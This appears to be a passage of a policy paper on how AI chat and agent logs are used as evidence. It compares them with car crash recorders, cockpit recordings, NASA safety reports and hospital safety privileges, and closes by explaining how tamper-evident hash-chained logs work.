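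Speed also needs less interpretation than words. Experts can dispute whether a sensor was accurate, but not what 76 mph means. The meaning of "leave that out" depends on the messages around it, so a lawyer who quotes one sentence from months of conversation can easily make it look worse than it was.

Telematics is the closer comparison to an agent's log, since the company holds the data, collects it continuously and can find new uses for it. Drivers have also fared worse with telematics. Herron and Beard benefited, but many more people found that a feature they had accepted for help with their driving was sending reports to insurers. An agent's log would attract more buyers than a list of hard stops, because it would show what a person planned to buy and how much they were willing to pay.

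A provider could copy the crash recorder by keeping a detailed log for a short time and saving it only when something went wrong, but it would be hard to know when that had happened. A car's sensors detect a crash within a fraction of a second, whereas nothing about the sale looked unusual when the listing went up, and the buyer took two weeks to find the fault. The agent would have to keep the detailed log for at least that long and save the relevant part when a complaint arrived. A short buffer would not be enough for harms that take years to appear.

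## What AI chat records have done in cases so far, and whether users hold back

Cars have recorded their drivers for two decades, but lawyers and police have used chat logs for only a few years. In the Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) describe a review of public records and local news stories that found 12 court cases citing chatbot logs over the past two years.

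The true number is almost certainly higher. Police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they obtain, and many cases end in a settlement or a guilty plea before anyone files the log in court. OpenAI alone gave governments the contents of 84 accounts in the second half of 2025. As with crash recorders, we also can't tell from these cases how often the records help people, because when a log clears someone early, there is usually no court case to find.

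### Four cases

A teenager identified in court filings only as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their apps had addicted him and harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them into the public record. In one, at age 14, he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

By late July 2026, R.K.C. had settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta, partly because his lawyers doubted that he could cope with a long trial. One of the lawyers said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended. Nothing in the Post's account contradicts this, though a lawyer in that position would probably say it even if it weren't true. The clearest harm is that strangers can now read what he wrote. A privilege like the one for psychotherapy might not have prevented this,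 because people who sue over their mental health usually have to let the other side see records about it.

In Springfield, Missouri, police suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars in a campus car park in August 2025. They woke him the following month, and he agreed to let them search his phone. At about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in, and later, "Is there any way they could know it was me". These messages led police to arrest him several days after the search. He pleaded guilty, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years' probation. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations With AI Become Evidence*, he had also told ChatGPT that he got away with it the year before, so the search may have pointed police to damage they weren't investigating.

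In Michigan, a tyre company sued a former salesman, claiming he had taken its customers to a rival. After several months of discovery, his own lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices to show he had nothing to hide. The company found that, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. It argued that he had tampered with evidence, and that the chat undermined his claim that he never signed a non-compete agreement. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally withheld information, and ordered him to pay some of the company's legal fees. The lawsuit continues.

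In the Florida stalking case, OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou without being asked. Zhou had been telling ChatGPT since March 2026 that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. In May, the FBI alerted police in Palm Beach County, who identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts since the breakup. Police arrested him that month and said that his messages to ChatGPT made his threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

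The chat log made the most difference in Florida. Missouri police already had a suspect, and the Michigan company was already suing, but Florida police might not have learned of the danger until the woman complained or Zhou attacked her.

The same case shows how little a chat log can prove about what a person has done. Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). If he had used an AI agent to shop for the guns, the agent's log could have shown whether it placed an order.

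### Records on the user's own device

Many of the 12 logs came from users' devices, according to *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a companion article from the Post carried by the Daily Herald. Police found Schaefer's messages on his phone, the tyre company found the salesman's on his devices, and the FBI found Heppner's exchanges with Claude on devices it had seized.

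Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post that people shouldn't consent when police ask them to open their phones, but most do. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may object to a request for an opponent's data if the requester hasn't exhausted the chance to get it from that opponent in discovery.

Several proposals aimed at providers would therefore have made no difference in Missouri or Michigan, because a provider's promise to insist on a warrant, or to notify the user of a subpoena, matters only when someone asks the provider for the records.

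Shorter retention could have helped Schaefer, because a chatbot app mostly displays conversations that the provider stores. OpenAI keeps the chats on ordinary personal accounts until the user deletes them. If it had deleted Schaefer's chats from the account after a week, officers who opened the app the next month would probably have found nothing. Deleting only the provider's internal records would not protect users from a phone search, because the chats would still appear in their accounts.

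These cases also count against giving the user a full copy of an agent log and then deleting the provider's. The only copy would then be with the user, where police and opponents already look, and people often hand over their records without a judge's involvement. A use restriction would at least apply wherever the log was found, though it would protect the user much less if it didn't also cover evidence that the log led to.

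### When the record helps the user

Chat logs can also be evidence against the provider. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. His parents found the conversations on his phone and used them as the basis of a lawsuit against OpenAI that August. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. If OpenAI had held the only copy of the conversations, his parents might never have known they had a reason to sue. This is a good reason to let users keep a copy, despite the risk that police or an opponent in court will find it.

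Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity does draw on an agent's records, but Amazon is using them against the provider and not against a shopper.

A chat log is less useful to the user when it leaves out the AI's replies. In the Florida case, an officer who reviewed the log said it contained Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. In a Brazilian case, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer's lawyer, who denies that he is guilty, says OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

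The model's replies could change how a judge reads the rest of the chat, for example by showing that the user was writing fiction or that the model kept the conversation going after the user tried to drop the subject. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports that prosecutors in a Pittsburgh stalking case allege ChatGPT encouraged the accused man to continue a threatening podcast. Without the replies, a court would see what the user did wrong but not what the provider's product did. An agent's log would have the same gap if it kept the seller's instructions but not the agent's drafts.

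### How often governments ask

Providers publish counts of the government requests they receive. In content requests, such as search warrants, authorities ask for what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. In non-content requests, such as subpoenas, they ask for details such as a name, an email address or payment information. In emergency requests, they ask for data to prevent a death or serious injury.

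| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled in six months, according to the latest figures in its *Trust & transparency*. Some of the increase must come from ChatGPT's growing number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data for both of its content requests, which covered eight accounts. It also received seven requests to preserve data.

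The table leaves out national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025.

These numbers are small for products with so many users, so very few people will have their chats taken by warrant. But the counts leave out civil subpoenas to the provider, as well as the two routes that mattered most in Missouri and Michigan, a phone search by consent and discovery between opponents. Apple counts requests from private parties in the United States as well as from governments, so AI companies presumably could too. Until they do, nobody can say how often someone in the car buyer's position asks a provider for a log.

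### When providers report users unasked

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police without a warrant. Software scans users' content and behaviour for signs of harm, and trained staff review what it flags and escalate the most worrying cases for deeper investigation. If staff conclude there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement, even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon or a time. According to the Daily Herald, Anthropic will disclose limited information if it honestly believes this is necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, so its test could cover some cases in which nobody is in physical danger.

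The US Stored Communications Act lets a provider give the government the contents of messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Fourth Amendment normally doesn't apply when a company reads its users' messages on its own initiative.

The best argument for reporting is the mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. People at OpenAI had read the suspect's chat record, and the company had already banned the account for breaking its rules, but it decided not to tell the Canadian authorities. Altman later apologised. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings, but it would have given police a chance to try.

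OpenAI has since promised to report users to law enforcement more readily. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, compared with 146 government requests for the contents of users' accounts in the previous six months.

It is hard to judge whether those referrals were justified because, as Rijo notes, OpenAI didn't say which countries received them, how many concerned a specific target or how many led to arrests. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. OpenAI may have prevented the murder of a child, or an innocent man may have lost almost two months of freedom. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The most useful figure it could include is the share of referrals that turned out to be false alarms.

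OpenAI also has a reason to report users too often. Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge killings and of a shooting at Florida State University have sued it over its safeguards, while a user it reports by mistake may have trouble suing.

Reporting threats of violence can be partly reconciled with the argument for loyalty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone may have to take steps to protect that person. If a therapist's duty of confidentiality has this limit, an AI agent's probably should too. But a therapist knows the patient, whereas OpenAI's software scans strangers' conversations, most of which are harmless. This exception also gives a provider no reason to report the car seller, because a hidden gearbox fault is far from an imminent danger to life.

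A provider that deleted everything after a few days would have much less evidence from which to recognise a danger. OpenAI points out that some risks become apparent only from a pattern across several conversations, and the log that federal agents gave the Florida police covered two months.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI made 126,597 in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. American law requires providers to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children when they learn of it. Most of Anthropic's reports came from software that matches uploads against known images, which doesn't depend on a long record of what the user said.

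### Whether people say less when they fear exposure

Kolodin, the sponsor of Arizona's privilege bill, argued that people get the best advice only if they can reveal everything. If fear of exposure makes them hold back, logs that can be obtained could harm millions of users who are never involved in a court case. To test this, we need to know whether people change what they type, because many who worry about privacy do nothing about it.

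Some of the best evidence on whether users hold back comes from Wikipedia traffic around June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US government's surveillance of the internet. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then fell immediately by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and the upward trend did not resume. Penney found no similar fall in sets of less sensitive articles.

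It is clearer that there was a drop than how large it was. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They asked people to rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to embarrass them or get them into trouble, then used Google's published index to track searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the American government fell by about two percentage points after the disclosures. In the United States, searches for terms that were only embarrassing changed little.

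People's own accounts suggest a larger reaction. The Pew Research Center surveyed 475 adults for *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015). Of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34% said they had taken at least one step to hide their information from the government. But a step could be as simple as changing a privacy setting, which doesn't necessarily affect what someone searches for or writes.

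These studies concern government surveillance that was in the news for months, whereas the car seller risks an ordinary lawsuit, which gets no such publicity. A 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, is a closer comparison. They played recordings of an imagined visit to a doctor to 562 Californian high-school students, some of whom heard the doctor promise confidentiality. About 47% of the students who heard a promise were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who didn't. The students were predicting their own behaviour, but Ford and colleagues assigned the recordings at random, so the promise probably caused the difference.

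Gale Lucas and colleagues measured behaviour more directly in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was only a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, showed sadness more intensely and struck observers as more open. This suggests that people might say less to an AI model if they pictured a lawyer or a police officer reading the conversation later.

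Many users don't seem to imagine their chats being used against them. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans for a 2025 study of people who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting what patients tell a licensed therapist also covered their chats. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but people who make it have no reason to hold back.

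Above the Law's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* draws on the Post's separate analysis of some 47,000 ChatGPT conversations to argue that people reveal far more than they should. That is some evidence against a large chilling effect, though it can't show what people chose not to type. Court cases have the same limitation. The Michigan salesman asked ChatGPT about a deleted email during a lawsuit, when he had every reason to be careful, but a more careful defendant would have left no such chat for the other side to find.

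Warnings about AI chats are becoming more common. After *Heppner*, more than a dozen large American law firms advised clients on how to keep their chats out of court, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. The advice shows what lawyers worry about, but clients may ignore it.

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024 and more than twice as many requests for copies of their data. It's unclear why users asked for deletion. They may have been tidying up, leaving the service or hiding something. The figures also predate the 2025 order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats, so they don't measure how users reacted to it.

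The evidence makes a modest chilling effect plausible, especially among people who know that someone may read what they write, but it doesn't yet show one among AI users. A provider could test for it by telling a random group of users, before they start, that a court could obtain the conversation, and then comparing how often they and other users mention health, money or legal trouble. Software could count the topics so that nobody would have to read the chats.

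Users who hold back from an agent could also hurt other people. A seller who has heard about the Missouri case might not tell the agent about the faulty gearbox. The agent would then write a listing that doesn't mention the fault, and would have no reason to warn the seller that leaving it out might be fraud. The buyer would still get a bad car, and the log would contain nothing to help prove what the seller knew.

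## Whether legal limits on safety records hold: evidence from aviation and medicine

A use restriction on agent logs could keep important evidence from the buyer of the car, so it is worthwhile only if courts respect it and it gives overseers more or better safety information. Supporters point to aviation, where investigators have relied on protected recordings and confidential reports for decades. Sceptics reply that judges allow such records to be disclosed when they matter most, and that an agent writes its log whether or not anyone promises to protect it.

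### How the law protects cockpit recordings

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder saves what the pilots say to each other and to air traffic controllers. Because it records conversation, it resembles an AI agent's log of a user's instructions more closely than a car's crash recorder does.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rule in paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 to the treaty that created it. A country investigating a crash may release cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation only if an authority it has chosen decides that the case for release outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones.

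ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how to apply this balancing test. The authority should first consider whether the requester can get the information elsewhere. If someone wants the recording for a trial, the authority must also find that the court can't settle an important disputed fact without it. The authority weighs other factors only after these steps, including why the record exists, whether the people recorded consent, and whether the record points to gross negligence or a crime.

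The rule protects cockpit recordings no matter who has them, but it protects witness statements and other records only while the investigators hold them. A restriction on agent logs would need to work like the protection for cockpit recordings, because police and opponents often find chat logs on the user's own device.

American law is more specific. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, may not release a cockpit recording to the public but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Section 1154 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* allows a judge to give the recording to a party in a lawsuit only after examining it privately and finding that the published transcript doesn't provide enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary.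 The judge must restrict its use to that lawsuit and seal it if it becomes evidence.

Publishing the relevant parts of the transcript probably protects the recording as much as the ban on discovery does, because injured passengers then have less reason to ask for the rest.

Pilots don't fully trust these limits. In *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA) asks ICAO to remove the exception from paragraph 5.12, complaining that recordings have ended up in the media and in lawsuits. IFALPA also wants less recorded, even though the use of recordings has long been restricted. It asks that recorders store only the current flight, and has separately argued that crews should keep a button that erases the recording.

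### Carroll-Byrne and the Halifax crash

In March 2015, an Air Canada flight from Toronto landed short of the runway at Halifax in wind and snow, and 25 of the 138 people on board went to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the manufacturer Airbus and others for negligence. Airbus asked for the cockpit recording. Canada's Transportation Safety Board had the only copy and opposed the request, as did the airline and the pilots.

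In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to produce a cockpit recording. Under Canadian law, these recordings stay confidential unless the person who wants one can show that the public interest in justice outweighs the privilege. The judge considers how relevant the recording is, how much it would prove and whether the case can be resolved fairly without it. The judge weighs these factors against the pilots' privacy and the effect on safety, which depends partly on pilots talking freely.

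The pilots' poor memories were the deciding factor. Airbus charted what they couldn't recall when its lawyers and others questioned them, including whether they had received weather updates and whether they had discussed using another runway or diverting. The first judge listened to the recording privately and found that only it could fill these gaps, which concerned facts central to the cause of the crash. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices saw no reason to overturn that finding. The other two thought the first judge had made several legal errors and would have sent the request to a different judge.

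The order covered only the relevant parts of the recording, which could go only to the parties and their lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers. The judge also required that it be destroyed after the case. Grossman, Pasalic and colleagues (2022), in *Privilege and the search for truth*, point out that the limits on who could receive the recording are much the same as those on any document disclosed in most Canadian lawsuits.

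Another part of the law did protect the pilots. It bans the use of cockpit recordings in disciplinary proceedings against them, with no balancing test, and the judge repeated that ban in his order. The airline couldn't discipline a pilot over a recorded remark, even if the passengers' lawyers used it to show negligence. Lawmakers could write a similar ban for agent logs, for example to stop an employer from disciplining a salesperson over private requests to an agent.

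The Safety Board argued that routine disclosure would make pilots speak less freely. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that this could happen but warned against exaggerating it. The Board also argued that pilots might erase recordings on purpose, and cited New Zealand, where crews may have disabled their recorders after a court ruling. The Court gave this argument no weight, reasoning that the law shouldn't create a privilege because people would otherwise break the rules. That reasoning suits a judge applying a statute, but legislators have to consider how people will react to a rule, including lawful reactions such as making a phone call instead of using an agent that keeps a log.

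If a judge applied the Canadian test to the car sale, the buyer would first have to question the seller and look for other evidence, such as a garage invoice. But if the seller claimed to have told the agent about the gearbox, only the log could confirm it. The judge would have a strong reason to open the log, and the buyer could read "leave that out". The test would still stop the buyer from searching months of unrelated instructions, but it wouldn't protect the seller's most damaging words when no other evidence could settle the case.

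### What British courts kept closed

British courts have sometimes protected investigators' records more firmly. After a helicopter crash in Norfolk killed four people in 2014, a coroner demanded the cockpit recording from the government's chief air accident inspector and fined him for refusing. The High Court cancelled the demands and the fines, according to ICAO's list of decisions on investigation records. The court saw no good reason for a coroner to repeat the investigators' work without evidence that it was flawed.

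In 2015 a vintage jet at the Shoreham air show crashed onto a road and killed 11 men. Sussex police wanted film from cameras in the cockpit and a record of what the pilot had told accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court released the film but kept the pilot's statements closed, because pilots might stop talking to investigators if the police could read what they said. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

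That division would suit an agent log fairly well. The cameras would have recorded what the pilot did without any promise of secrecy, whereas his statements existed because he had agreed to help a safety investigation. The listing and the approvals resemble the film. The instruction "leave that out" does too in one respect, because the seller typed it to get something done, not to help improve safety. The pilot's statements are more like an explanation the seller might give a safety investigator after the sale went wrong.

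### Confidential reports to NASA

The United States has run a system for collecting such explanations since 1976. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

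The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports because NASA has no power to punish pilots. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what pilots get in return. If a pilot breaks a flying rule and reports it, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

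- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

The "inadvertent" standard can be hard to meet. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still found the conduct was not inadvertent, so the pilot lost the waiver.

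The FAA also promises not to use the reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. But if it learns of a violation from another source, it can investigate as usual. This promise resembles the protection in *Kastigar*, though it binds the FAA and doesn't create a privilege in lawsuits.

NASA doesn't have to rely on that promise alone, because for most reports it soon has no name to give a court. Each report has a strip with the sender's name on it, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. Staff then remove other details that could identify the people involved. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

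Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use the system heavily. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could fix the problems. NASA says the reports also contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unrelated conversation during critical parts of a flight.

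### Hospital safety reports and the Charles case

American hospitals wanted similar protection because a candid report about a mistake could become evidence in a malpractice suit. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 US hospital patients a year. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005 to help hospitals share what they learned from such errors.

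Under the Act, a hospital can collect reports and analysis in an internal safety system and send them to an outside patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across hospitals. The Act keeps this material, called patient safety work product, out of civil lawsuits and most other proceedings, in both state and federal courts, with a narrow exception for serious need in criminal cases. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what treatment the doctors gave.

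The privilege can also prevent regulators from obtaining records, which is one of Robbins's objections to a privilege for AI conversations. In 2012, an Illinois appeals court refused to let the state's licensing department obtain reports of medication errors by three Walgreens pharmacists, because Walgreens had prepared the reports for a patient safety organisation.

In Florida, patients' right to see records prevailed over a hospital's claim to secrecy. The state's voters had amended its constitution in 2004 to give patients access to hospital records about "adverse medical incidents", including those involving other patients. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at Southern Baptist Hospital, her family sued for malpractice and asked for such records. The hospital handed over some but withheld others, arguing that it had placed them in its safety system and that the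 federal Act overrode the state constitution.

An appeals court agreed with the hospital, but Florida's Supreme Court reversed in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). It held that the Act didn't protect reports that state law required hospitals to make and keep, and that a hospital couldn't make them secret by choosing where to store them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

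Agent logs would be open to the same challenge, since a provider might use one log to fix faults, settle complaints, show users what they bought and comply with record-keeping laws. If a restriction covered only records made for safety, a buyer could argue that the log of the car sale was also kept for other reasons. Legislators could avoid that argument by listing the protected parts of the log, such as the reasoning text, regardless of why the provider keeps them.

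*Charles* also shows that a privilege for internal reviews can benefit the organization that conducts them. Suppose a provider's staff had found in an internal review, months earlier, that its agent often removed mentions of defects from listings. An honest seller trying to recover money from the provider would want that review, much as the Charles family wanted the hospital's reports. A law modelled on the Patient Safety Act might let the provider withhold it.

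### Whether protection produces more reports

The strongest evidence that legal protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 Danish law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. However, the new system also made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection. NASA's reporting figures have a similar weakness, because air traffic grew over the same decades and filing a report became much easier.

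Hospital leaders believe that confidentiality matters. Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed hospital leaders in six states for *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005). About 69% thought that a mandatory state system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents even within the hospital. But these leaders also had an interest in avoiding lawsuits, and 79% expected such a system to encourage more lawsuits.

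Susan Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review* (1999) compared states by how strongly they protected hospitals' reviews of their doctors from use in court. Every state gave some protection. The study found no sign that hospitals in states with stronger protection took more action against doctors, as measured by their reports to a national database. Penalties for failing to report did seem to make a difference. A disciplinary action is not the same as a candid account of a mistake, but the finding still directly challenges the idea that keeping reviews out of court makes institutions more open about their failures.

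Other problems may keep staff from reporting more than legal risk does. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff had failed to report 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample of Medicare cases, often because they didn't see the event as something to report. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 773 Australian doctors and nurses for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). The barrier both groups mentioned most often was never hearing what happened after they filed a report.

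Together, these studies suggest that people report more when they don't expect punishment and can see that someone will use the report. There is much less evidence that keeping records out of civil lawsuits has the same effect. NASA's system is probably the most successful of these examples, and it relies mostly on removing names and on the regulator's waiver of penalties, not on courts excluding evidence.

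Agent logs also differ from reports because software writes them automatically, so a use restriction can't increase their number the way a promise of confidentiality can increase the number of reports. A restriction could improve what the logs contain if users would otherwise hold back, but evidence for this effect among AI users is still limited. It might also make providers more willing to keep logs, though a law requiring them to do so would be more direct.

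### Which protections could work for AI agents

| Record | Who holds it | What an injured person can still use | When the protection gives way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian cockpit recording | An independent safety board | Testimony and other evidence of the flight | A judge finds that justice outweighs the privilege |
| Report to NASA | NASA, without the sender's name | Evidence from any other source | The report describes a crime or an accident |
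| American hospital safety report | The hospital and an outside safety body | Medical records and testimony | Serious need in a criminal case, or a court finds the report had another purpose |
| Agent log | Usually the provider | The listing, messages, payment and testimony | No special protection yet |

Limits on safety records have held best when an independent body kept the records. NASA can promise confidentiality because it doesn't discipline pilots or pay compensation after a crash. An AI provider might have to defend its own agent in court, and it may want to use the log to improve its products. If it promised to read the log only for safety, users would have little way to check. Passing selected logs to an outside body would help, but that body would have to remove far more than names, because the errands in a log can identify the person who requested them.

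The protected record has usually been narrow too. A cockpit recorder covers one workplace, and the sterile cockpit rule keeps personal conversation off the recording below 10,000 feet. Canadian judges still remove private remarks unrelated to the crash. No equivalent rule limits what users tell an agent, and a user might mention the gearbox and a medical test in the same message. A restriction limited to certain kinds of record, such as the agent's reasoning text, would be easier for courts to apply than one covering everything the user said.

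Courts have been more willing to keep a record closed when the person asking for it had other evidence. The buyer of the car has some other evidence, but none of it shows whether the seller or the agent left out the gearbox. Letting the buyer see the record of edits and approvals would therefore reduce the pressure to open the private conversation.

The people protected also differ. Pilots, nurses and controllers are trained professionals whose candour helps protect passengers and patients. They have rules about what to report, and pilots have associations that can send lawyers to court, as Air Canada's pilots did in *Carroll-Byrne*. An agent's user is usually a private person with no union and no training in what counts as a safety problem. The user is also more likely to have misused the agent for personal gain, for example by hiding a gearbox fault when selling a car, whereas a pilot who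 lands short of the runway is in danger along with the passengers.

This weakens the case for protecting the whole log, but not the case for a reporting system like NASA's. A seller who found that the agent had left the gearbox out of the listing could report the mistake to an independent body, which would remove the seller's name and look for the same fault in other sales. The report would be confidential, and the log would remain available under the ordinary rules of evidence. A seller who typed "leave that out" would get no protection, just as a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver.

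It is hard to give users a reason to report. A pilot who writes to NASA may keep a licence, but no regulator is threatening the car seller, who may prefer to say nothing and hope the buyer doesn't notice. The system could offer the seller a quick explanation of what went wrong, or help correcting the sale before it led to a lawsuit. Providers could also be required to report such faults themselves, with penalties if they didn't, which fits Scheutzow's findings better than a promise of secrecy.

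## Whether overseers can check an agent without a readable file on its user

NASA can learn from a pilot's mistake without keeping the pilot's name. If overseers could similarly check an AI agent without reading what its user typed, much of the conflict over agent logs would disappear. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 30 specialists discussed this problem. They call it a paradox because the records that make an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. They would judge any solution by whether regulators, courts and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal details.

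Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on this question in August 2026. Anthropic had decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used its most capable models, and called this essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI said it could look for such attacks without its staff seeing what customers wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

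### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log shows whether anyone has changed it. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

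h(i) = H(h(i-1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Three entries from the car sale might look like this, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The seller asks the agent to sell the car and says the gearbox slips | 0000 | 4f2a |
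| 2 | The agent drafts a listing that mentions the gearbox | 4f2a | b81c |
| 3 | The agent shortens the draft and drops the gearbox | b81c | 09d7 |

Suppose the provider wanted to hide its agent's mistake and rewrote entry 2 so that the draft never mentioned the gearbox. The fingerprint of entry 2 would change from b81c to, say, 77e0. Entry 3 would still contain b81c, so anyone who recomputed the chain would see the mismatch.

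The provider could also recompute entry 3, and the new chain would look valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system with this kind of log, warns that whoever controls both the log and the software that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also cut entries off the end, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The remedy is to give someone else the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Suppose the seller's phone received "3 entries, 09d7" on the day of the sale. If the provider later produced a different history, the seller could prove it.

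The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked fingerprints to prove when a document existed. A related design now protects the certificates that identify websites.

It also takes little time and storage. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured a typical logging time of about 48 microseconds per agent step, which comes to about a twentieth of a second for 1,000 steps. Each entry used 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log.

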